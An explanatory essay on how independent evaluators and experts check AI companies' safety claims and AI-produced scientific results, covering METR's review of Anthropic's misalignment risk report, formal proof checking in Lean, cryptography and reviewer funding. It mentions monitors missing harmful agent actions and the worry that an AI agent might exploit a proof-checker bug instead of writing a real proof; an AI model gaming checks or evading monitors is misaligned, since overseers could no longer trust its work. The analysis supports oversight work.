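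Despite these limits, there are good reasons to work inside a company. METR found one problem at Anthropic that it said an outsider would have been very unlikely to spot without knowing the company's systems. An evaluator on the premises can also ask an engineer what a document leaves out, and compare the answer with what she sees. The company's secrets also stay on its own machines, which Charnock and colleagues argue makes embedded work safer for the company than sending login details to an evaluator over the internet.

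An evaluator who eats lunch with the same engineers for a year, however, may come to trust them more than she should. Charnock and colleagues suggest that her colleagues outside the company should periodically review her findings. Confidentiality rules could make that difficult. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. This protects the company from leaks, but the colleagues best placed to challenge an embedded evaluator may not be allowed to see her evidence.

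### The companies' promises and the argument over publishing

In September 2026, under growing public and political pressure, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to make embedded assessments a regular practice. Dario Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to them. He offered an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman then said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but made no comparable commitment.

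Amodei's offer goes well beyond the pilots because it has no end date. But it isn't a contract, and he can withdraw it. Kalkar and colleagues, whose foundation promotes a different model of evaluation, object to embedding evaluators at all. They argue that it normalises evaluating AI on the companies' terms and draws attention away from the hospitals, banks and other organisations that use the models. An evaluator inside Anthropic could learn a great deal about how the company monitors its agents without learning anything about how a hospital uses Claude.

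According to Kalkar and colleagues, tensions over publishing the findings were already threatening the evaluations' independence by November. The companies and their critics broadly agree that some things should stay secret, such as customers' data and the details of flaws in a company's defences. It is harder to settle who decides what else should stay secret.

The terms of the OpenAI investigation let the company redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms. METR reported that it had disclosed every redaction important to its conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for that, but it is much better than no statement. Amodei proposed a narrower right, under which Anthropic could remove material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to others, but couldn't remove a finding merely because it was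 unfavourable.

A company could call many findings "commercially sensitive." Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's monitors miss 40% of the harmful actions in a test. The company might say that competitors could learn from the figure how its monitoring works, and it might be right. But publishing the figure would also embarrass the company, and nobody outside could tell which reason for withholding it mattered more. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the 40% figure and withhold the kinds of action the monitors missed, but the company has little incentive to offer this if it alone makes the decision.

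Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control, publish detailed reports at least every three months, and say whether any redaction affects their conclusions. They also want each company to publish which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects the others. But they also discuss a much weaker option, an exit clause that lets a company block the findings and leaves the public with only the purpose and dates of the assessment. The clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would remove the reports the public most needs, because companies would have the strongest reason to use it when the findings were bad.

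Companies also worry that if an evaluator writes down a weakness, a court may order someone to hand over the document. A court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While embedded assessments remain voluntary, a company that agrees to one takes on a legal risk that its rivals can avoid by refusing. That is a fair reason to require assessments of every large AI company, as Illinois will from 2028, but a weak reason to let companies decide which findings to release.

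### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

An October 2026 assessment by METR shows both the value of company access and its limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers didn't intend.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but it attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than to the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

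That last doubt greatly reduces how much comfort anyone can take from the verdict. Suppose there is a 10% chance beforehand that the risk is really high, and that a company's assessment correctly reports a low risk 95% of the time. Let *m* be the chance that it misses a high risk. Then:

chance the risk is high after a "low" verdict = 0.1*m* ÷ (0.1*m* + 0.9 × 0.95)

If the assessment misses a high risk only 10% of the time, a "low" verdict cuts the chance that the risk is high from 10% to about 1.2%. If it misses one 70% of the time, the chance falls only to 7.6%. The verdict would be worded the same in both cases. Readers can learn from METR's criticism that the second case may be nearer the truth, but they couldn't have learned that from Anthropic's conclusion alone.

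METR's review is good evidence that an evaluator can depend on a company for access and still criticise it. METR had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in 2025 and had worked in Anthropic's offices in March, so it had a relationship to protect. It also uses Anthropic's models in its research. It still published a blunt criticism of a central safety claim. The ban on company money may have helped, as may the risk to METR's reputation if it approved a weak report.

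Access also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. A reviewer who refused all cooperation on principle would have seen only the more flattering public evidence.

But the public can't examine those examples. Readers know that they made Anthropic's monitoring look worse, but not how much worse or whether METR interpreted them correctly. Anthropic may have had sound security reasons to withhold them, but it still decided what the public would see. An evaluator that was less independent, or bound by a more restrictive confidentiality agreement, might not have mentioned them at all.

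METR's agreement about the overall risk is better supported than Anthropic's safeguards are, because outsiders can partly check it. Anyone can measure what a released model can do, although the companies' internal models may be stronger. That support will weaken as models improve, because once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the argument for low risk will have to depend on its training and the company's monitoring, which outsiders can examine only with permission. The review appeared on 20 October but covered the situation in July, so readers got an outside opinion about three months late.

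A second evaluator could check METR's interpretation of the withheld examples without making them public. For example, Anthropic could let a government institute see the same material and report only whether it agreed with METR. This would be most useful if the second team didn't share METR's background, methods and social ties, but few such teams exist.

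## How outside experts have checked AI results in the sciences

METR could tell readers that Anthropic had withheld evidence about its monitoring, but not what the evidence was. Scientific results are often easier to check, because a proof or calculation can contain everything a reader needs to judge it. In 2026 AI models produced major results in mathematics, cryptography, biology and physics, and outside experts tried to check them. How much they could verify depended mostly on how much of the evidence they could see and test themselves.

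### Proofs that people read

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Mathematicians can check a written proof without access to the model that produced it, because they only need to judge whether each step follows from the earlier ones. But most people can't do this themselves, so they have to trust the mathematicians who did.

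This kind of checking takes a lot of expert time. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, writes in a post on his Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Three have since been retracted because of a sign error. Having nine people read each paper carefully would take 6,498 readings.

AI can also help readers check proofs. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that a human-written, 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis appeared in November, and that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

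### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Writing such proofs by hand is slow. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 an Anthropic model wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

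Suppose a proof has to show that a whole number *n* is even:

1. The proof has already established that *n* is divisible by 4.
2. It cites a theorem from Lean's library: any number divisible by 4 is divisible by 2.
3. Lean compares the theorem's condition with the fact from step 1. They match, so it accepts that *n* is divisible by 2.
4. That is the definition of "even", so the proof is complete.

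If step 1 had established only that *n* is divisible by 6, Lean would reject step 3 because the cited theorem wouldn't apply, even though the conclusion would still be true. A long proof may contain millions of such steps, and many draw on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 formally proved theorems.

In the proof assistant Lean, a small program called the kernel makes the final check of every proof. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that the kernel is the part of Lean that people have to trust. They don't have to trust a proof's author, whether that is an expert, a fraud or a language model, because the kernel accepts a proof only if its steps follow. They also don't have to rely on a particular reviewer, since anyone with a large enough computer can run the same check.

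The kernel can have bugs, and AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner hasn't seen one try without being told to. The usual precaution is to run several checkers by different authors, since these are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

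### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. He published only Lean code, about 17 million lines of it, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many pages at 50 a day would take almost 14 years.

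Eight days earlier, Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any such code. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and certified the proof as correct.

| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? | It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
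| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | Two independent tools compared it with Mathlib's version |
| Could it be exploiting a bug? | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it |

University mathematicians did some of this checking. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a check on the University of Waterloo's own servers. All 175,187 files compiled, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. At MIT, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, posted the files needed to repeat his checks. The fastest check takes under four minutes on a powerful machine.

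Both men ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the company's product helped check the company's result. That would be a serious problem in most kinds of review, but it matters little here because the checking programs produced the verdicts. If Claude Code had misreported one, other people running the same file would have got a different answer.

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran six checkers on it, and all six accepted it.

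### What a person still has to read

A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't confirm that the statement means what people think it means. In Mathlib's version, the Riemann hypothesis is that every complex number *s* at which the zeta function equals zero has real part 1/2, unless *s* is 1 or one of the known exceptions (−2, −4, −6 and so on). This is short enough for a number theorist to compare with a textbook in a few minutes.

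The statement also predates the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added the statement to Mathlib, and Loeffler had support from the European Research Council. People outside Anthropic had therefore decided what would count as success before the company had anything to submit.

Alpöge's release also proves the hypothesis for a wider family of functions, Dirichlet L-functions, and supplies its own statements for them. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through these statements clause by clause. Two of them cover only zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0. If the author had written "greater than or equal to", the statements would have included genuine zeros at 0 and been false.

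Buzzard gives a simpler example of a misstated theorem. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any whole number *n* above 2. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so a version that doesn't exclude 0 is false. People would notice that mistake when nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally writes a theorem about numbers that are both even and odd, Lean will accept a proof, though no such numbers exist.

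Reading the statement of a formal proof can take a lot of work. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. He also looked at 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code and found about 38 (13%) where the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

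A reviewer may depend on the company for equipment when a proof is very large. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims until he had seen the code compile, so Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores. Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he had been working on a formal proof of the same theorem, so any bias he had was probably against Anthropic.

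### The Fields medallists' letter

Mathematicians also have to decide what a result is worth. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration about this. One of them, Tao (2026), posted the full text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

The medallists argue that solving a famous problem is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that companies harm the subject by treating such problems as benchmarks. They do not complain that AI's proofs are wrong. After a human proof, mathematicians traditionally spend years giving talks, simplifying the argument and teaching it to students. Companies often rush to announce AI solutions, without time to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite the earlier work they draw on. The medallists say this raises severe questions of attribution and plagiarism.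 They also point out that AI's ideas would never be fully developed without "willing mathematicians".

They accept that AI could speed up real understanding, and think the outcome depends largely on who controls the technology. They know the field very well, but they also have a profession to protect, and their warning is a forecast, since they offer no data on whether students or ideas have suffered so far.

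The declaration had over 7,000 signatures within a week, according to *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Proofs and Prompts also printed a reply by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argued that what counts as understanding has always changed. He wrote that some human proofs already exceed what any one person can absorb, and that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI's. Nguyen's employer builds such systems, so he has a stake in the question too.

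Jacob Tsimerman, who had joined OpenAI in July, isn't among the 25 medallists who signed the letter. His absence is weak evidence of his employer's influence, because many other medallists didn't sign either. One of them, Gowers, explained his decision in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026).

The Riemann proof, which came ten weeks later, illustrates the medallists' concern, because everyone could know that it was correct before anyone outside Anthropic could explain it. Rubinstein began writing a guide to the proof with the help of three companies' AI tools. By 22 November the guide had reached 265 pages, but it still depended on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove. It also included a census of the published results that the Lean code uses, which is relevant to credit because Lean doesn't show whose idea a step was.

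### Cryptographers and Anthropic's attack

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published an internal Claude model's results on post-quantum cryptography, methods that should keep data safe from future quantum computers. The most prominent result was a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematical problem behind two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reported that the proofs had passed a check in the proof assistant Lean. But a bank would need more than a valid proof to decide whether to stop using the standards.

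The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, took up that question the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that, against the standards as they are, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older ones. Its importance lies in how slowly its cost grows as the problem gets larger. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old attack takes 2^(0.3*n*) steps on a problem of size *n*, and a new one takes 2^(10 × (log₂ *n*)²):

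| Problem size *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2⁷⁷ | 2⁶⁴⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2¹²²⁹ | 2¹⁴⁴⁰ |
| 16,384 | 2⁴⁹¹⁵ | 2¹⁹⁶⁰ |

In this example, the new attack is far better at the largest size but useless at the smallest. The two standards keep *n* at 256 and add components to become stronger, so the improvement doesn't currently threaten them. The panel estimated, with help from AI models, that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

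It also expected the attack to improve soon. It advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum methods, choose the highest security level they can, and combine systems that rely on different mathematics. This advice is based on the cryptographers' experience of how attacks develop, which a proof checker cannot provide.

It is hard to tell how independent the CIRG panel was. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported its launch on 29 November. Anthropic had sent its results to several of the members on 16 November, so the company chose at least some of its own first reviewers. CIRG's website lists each member's affiliation and says that they serve in a personal capacity. It doesn't say how the group chose its members, who funds it, or whether any of them has worked for an AI company. People had evidently asked whether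 the group belonged to Anthropic, since Kanchwala's article is headlined *'Not An Anthropic Group'*.

The list reveals some of the members' interests. Most members work at universities, but one is also affiliated with a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Another, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, helped design both standards, so he had reason to hope the attack would fail. Neither tie is evidence that the assessment is wrong, but a short declaration of interests would have helped readers.

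NIST (2026), the agency responsible for the standards, stated on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident. NIST is publicly funded and doesn't need Anthropic's goodwill, but it was judging its own standards. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026), who isn't on the panel, also called the result completely theoretical. Their agreement is more reassuring than any one of these opinions alone because their interests differ.

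Outsiders can't as easily check Anthropic's reports that it found no better attacks on some systems. Both standards use lattices (grids of points) with extra algebraic structure, which the new attack exploits. Other systems use lattices without that structure. Anthropic said it had found no better non-quantum attacks on mainstream systems of either kind, and no better quantum attacks on the unstructured kind. The panel counted this, together with some of Anthropic's other results, as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure, but did not extend that conclusion to the two standards. How much a failed search shows depends on the effort behind it, so the panel asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted attack, and how much work they put into each.

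Experts could do even less to check a separate set of discoveries. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had told the US government and were consulting it on what to disclose and when. Valsorda had to work from the wording of an official advisory. He inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used family of systems, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that the experts who could explain the discoveries are staying quiet, and wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk. There are good reasons not to publish instructions for breaking encryption, but until independent cryptographers see the work, the public has only the word of two companies and a government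 that there is no immediate threat.

### The CRISPR dispute

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

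In The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic responded that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them.

These accounts are compatible. Anthropic could be right about the transcripts and Mestre right about the human guidance, or two groups could have found the same thing in the same kind of data. Biologists can look for the enzymes in the databases themselves, and laboratory experiments can show what the system does, which was still unknown in early October. Neither check would show how much Claude did on its own, which would take Anthropic's records of the instructions its staff gave and the steps the agents took. If all 950 agents ran the whole time, those records cover almost 20,000 hours of work, or about ten years for one full-time reader, so a reviewer would have to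 sample them or search them with another AI model.

The Copenhagen researchers had worked on the same problem, which helped them spot the resemblance but also put them in competition with Anthropic for credit. They were Anthropic's customers too, and the dispute arose partly because they had shared unpublished work with its model. A biologist who expects to review AI companies' discoveries may now prefer to keep her own ideas out of their chatbots, but she would give up a tool that her competitors use.

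### When the model knows more than the grader

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3. Graders had first marked several of its answers wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions.

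This will happen more often as a model improves. Suppose that 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, that the model's mistakes are independent of the key's, and that the model and the key never give the same wrong answer.

| Answers the model gets right | Answers marked wrong | Share of those that are really right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 33.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 14.5% | 31% |
| 98% | 6.9% | 71% |

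A grader who trusts the answer key will usually be correct when grading the weakest model, but most of the mistakes she marks for the strongest model will be errors in the key. The strongest model will therefore score 93.1% instead of 98%.

Rechecking only the answers that differ from the key can raise the model's score but never lower it. If the model and the key contain the same error, perhaps because both follow the same faulty textbook, nobody will recheck it. A fairer procedure would also recheck a random sample of the answers that match the key, and would hide from the physicists which solution came from the model.

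A grader can still be useful when the model is better than she is, because checking a calculation is often easier than producing it. A physicist who compares the model's derivation with her own can find the line where they differ, then test it in a simple case or work out the numbers on a computer. She also needs enough time. The graders in Wen and colleagues' experiment were too rushed to catch persuasive errors. A model that can find a real mistake in her work might also persuade her to give up a correct answer.

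These methods work because TheoPhysEval's problems are well defined and have a final answer. If a model instead proposes a research programme or judges that a drug is worth testing, a weaker expert may not find any line she can show to be wrong. She may have to wait for experimental results, and a company may act on the advice before they arrive.

### Where independent people matter most

Formal proofs of established conjectures depend least on independent experts. Even if AI companies had hired every number theorist, anyone else with a large computer could still have checked Alpöge's code against Mathlib's statement. But someone outside the companies had to write that statement first. When a company supplies both the proof and the statement, an outside reader still has to compare them with the mathematics.

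Judging how important a result is takes more people, with different interests. No single cryptographer could settle whether the lattice attack was a threat, and a panel of only the standards' designers or only Anthropic's consultants would have been much less convincing than a mixed one.

Independent experts matter most when a company makes a claim about its own conduct: how much its staff guided a discovery, how hard it searched for an attack, or why a weakness it won't describe poses no immediate danger. Outsiders can't check these claims by rerunning the work, and even experts can do little without access to the company's records. A regulator with only a few independent experts should probably have them examine those records and use Lean, a proof-checking program, to check the proofs.

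## Rules and funding that keep reviewers independent

Researchers have tested several ways to protect reviewers' judgement, mostly in industries other than AI. The strongest evidence concerns who chooses and pays the reviewer. Lawmakers have begun to write rules for AI reviewers, but so far they have mostly let AI companies choose and pay their own.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Many factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. About half stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator changed the rules:

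1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements properly.
3. Engineers visited a random sample of factories after the audit and measured again.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more accurately when they were hired and paid under the new rules.

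Because the researchers changed several rules together, the experiment can't show which one mattered most. A simple comparison suggests how they work. A lenient report pays if:

extra chance of repeat work × value of that work > chance of a re-check × cost of getting caught

Suppose leniency raises an AI evaluator's chance of another contract by 30 percentage points, and the contract is worth $500,000 to her, so she gains $150,000 on average. If a second team re-checks one report in ten and getting caught would cost her $1 million in lost work, she loses $100,000 on average, so she still profits from leniency. Re-checking one report in five would raise the expected loss to $200,000 and make honesty more profitable. Assigning evaluators at random would also remove the incentive to be lenient, since the company could no longer offer her repeat work.

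A soot measurement is easier to re-check than a judgement such as whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate. Gujarat's regulator could also punish factories that exceeded pollution limits, which gave them a reason to pollute less once auditors reported honestly. Few AI evaluators report to anyone who can punish the companies they evaluate.

### Credit ratings and the freedom to shop around

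Credit rating agencies once charged the investors who used their ratings, but later began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974, so between those years issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid Standard & Poor's. Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). Standard & Poor's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors were paying for them. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The rise was mainly in bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had weaker credit, where the agency had the most reason to please the issuer.

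Issuers could also choose among agencies. Kalkar and colleagues write that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that failed to get a top rating for a bundle of mortgages would go to another agency that would give it one. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, so issuers' payments don't fully explain the downgrades. Congress later told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system for assigning agencies, but issuers still generally choose and pay them.

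A company that shops around for reviews can distort the published results even when every reviewer is honest. In the earlier example of a company whose safeguards fall just short of the pass mark, one unbiased reviewer would wrongly pass it 34% of the time. If the company could privately commission three reviews and publish the best, it would get a pass 72% of the time. Listing every review publicly before it starts would expose this without changing who pays.

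### How a pooled fund for AI would work

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are bodies licensed or designated under a law to assess AI systems against set criteria. One authority would decide which organisations qualify. A separately governed administrator would handle the money and assign the work, as follows:

1. A law obliges AI companies to pay in advance. The administrator sets each company's fee according to how much work its models will need, on a sliding scale.
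2. IVOs bid for each review with a written plan that covers the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need.
3. A committee whose members serve fixed terms and declare their conflicts picks the winner. It compares prices only among bids that are good enough, and rotates the work when several IVOs qualify.
4. The company can object to an IVO because of a documented conflict or a gap in its qualifications, but can't choose a replacement.
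5. The administrator pays in stages, for example when the IVO delivers its evidence and its final report. It doesn't see the findings, so it can't reward or punish them.

Suppose the fund needs $60 million for a year and divides the cost strictly by workload:

company's fee = total budget × its share of the work

A company whose models account for a quarter of the work would pay $15 million, however its reviews turned out. Part of the total would go into a reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original reviewers could veto. Other parts would pay for training, shared methods, public reporting and the fund's administration.

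Kalkar and colleagues would forbid paying a reviewer more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Gujarat's second-year bonus rewarded accuracy instead. An AI fund could do the same by paying a bonus when a second team reproduces a finding, but only for questions with a checkable answer. On matters of judgement, reviewers would earn the bonus by guessing what their colleagues will think, which would discourage a reviewer who notices something new.

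The funding of Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms, shows where the plan could go wrong. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years, and the company can't end a board member's contract without the trustees' consent. But the board still needs Meta to top up the trust, so it depends on the company's goodwill in the long run. A compulsory fee avoids that problem.

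Drug companies have paid compulsory fees towards US reviews of their products since 1992, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs to approve. But the fee programme expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates the next one with the industry. The companies don't choose who reviews a drug, but they have some influence over the reviewers' budget and deadlines. An AI fund would face the same pressure, probably more strongly, because a few companies would supply most of the money. Kalkar and colleagues want a publicly accountable body to approve the fund's budget and fees, and independent accountants to audit it every year.

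The US government and the motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. Separate committees choose and review its research without the sponsors' involvement. Government money makes it harder for the industry to deprive the institute of funds, but also exposes it to government budget cuts.

### What disclosure achieves

Disclosure is cheaper than a fund and needs no new institution. It helps readers decide when to look more closely and lets others study whether ties affect findings, but only if researchers disclose their ties. In their 2025 essay, Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta's research site names more than 1,000 people who received its grants or fellowships, while a publication database lists only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledge Meta's funding. These figures don't give a rate of non-disclosure, because some recipients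 will have published nothing relevant and others several papers, but one would expect more than 472 papers from so many researchers.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that journals ask authors about conflicts of interest several times during publication, record the conflicts in a shared database, and penalize authors who hide them, for example by retraction. The database could also help with expert contractors who don't know which AI company they work for. Data vendors could enter the client's name confidentially, and an editor or regulator could then check for a conflict.

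Even complete disclosure may not protect the reader. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to guess the value of jars of coins. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance and got advice from other students who could examine it closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. The researchers told only some of the guessers about this conflict of interest.

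The jars held about $18 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested about $20 when the conflict was hidden and about $24 when the guesser knew about it. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough. They guessed less accurately and earned less than guessers who didn't know, while their advisers earned more.

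Cain and colleagues suggest that an adviser who discloses a conflict of interest may feel free to exaggerate because the other person has had fair warning, or may exaggerate to make up for the discount she expects. Either explanation could apply to an AI evaluator who declares a company's fee on the first page and then writes a generous report. But the advisers in the study were students who would never meet the guessers again, while an evaluator publishes under her own name and is embarrassed if others find that she was wrong.

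Disclosure can also lead people to refuse conflicts of interest. In the experiments in *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers who could turn down the incentive that created the conflict did so more often when they would have to disclose it. Disclosure might therefore work better on AI evaluators who can refuse a company's consulting work than on those who depend on that work. It should also work better when it goes to somebody who can act on it, such as a committee that can appoint a different evaluator. A patient who learns of the tie while reading about a medical chatbot can only guess how much to discount the finding.

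### Recusal, shares and cooling-off periods

Kalkar and colleagues would require reviewers to recuse themselves, or step aside, if they or their close family hold shares in the company under review. This rule is easy to apply, but its effect on decisions is uncertain. Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 meetings of the committees that advise the FDA on drugs, in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings*. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant had declared a conflict. Excluding these people would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at most meetings, but would never have changed which side had the majority. A few conflicted reviewers can sway an AI assessment written by two or three people more easily than they can sway a panel's vote.

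The main objection to strict rules, that they might exclude most of the competent people, is much weaker if a tie to one company doesn't bar a reviewer from assessing the others. Suppose there are 100 qualified evaluators and five AI companies, and that each evaluator's ties to different companies are unrelated:

| Chance of a tie to any given company | Evaluators left if any tie excludes them | Evaluators left for each company if only a tie to that company does |
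|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 90 |
| 20% | 33 | 80 |
| 50% | 3 | 50 |

The same people often have several ties, so a general ban would probably leave more evaluators than this. The narrower rule still excludes far fewer people. Recent ties also matter more than old ones, and a time limit lets people return to the pool.

A cooling-off period makes a reviewer wait before she joins a company she has assessed. If a job there would pay her an extra $200,000 a year for five years, a one-year wait removes only a fifth of the gain. The wait does more to stop the company from making an offer during a review and to let the reviewer's inside knowledge go out of date. The evidence on credit analysts suggests that it could also make reviews less accurate, since the hope of a job in industry made the analysts more accurate in general. A ban limited to the company under review would keep much of that incentive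 while removing the strongest temptation, which is to favour a possible employer.

Reviewers can also depend on a company for other business. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for selling it other services. Enron collapsed the next year amid an accounting scandal, and Congress then barred auditors from selling many such services to the companies they audit. By the same logic, Kalkar and colleagues say that IVOs shouldn't sell advice or repairs to the AI companies they evaluate. A large consultancy could cope with this rule more easily than a small one, which might have few other customers. The reviewer who found a flaw may be the best person to fix it, but she can describe a remedy in her report without selling it separately.

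### What the laws require

Since May 2026, three US states have passed laws on AI reviews, but only Illinois requires a company to undergo one. The table is based on the texts of the laws and on Kalkar and colleagues' survey of legislation up to October 2026.

| Measure | Status | Does it provide for compulsory reviews? | What it does about reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, May 2026 | No | The state may approve up to five IVOs in a pilot |
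| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028 for the largest developers | Sets conditions for auditors but doesn't license them |
| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | No | The state will designate IVOs that apply |
| California AB 1405 | Law, September 2026 | No | Auditors must register from 2029 |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | It outlines audits of frontier models every six months | A federal centre would license IVOs |
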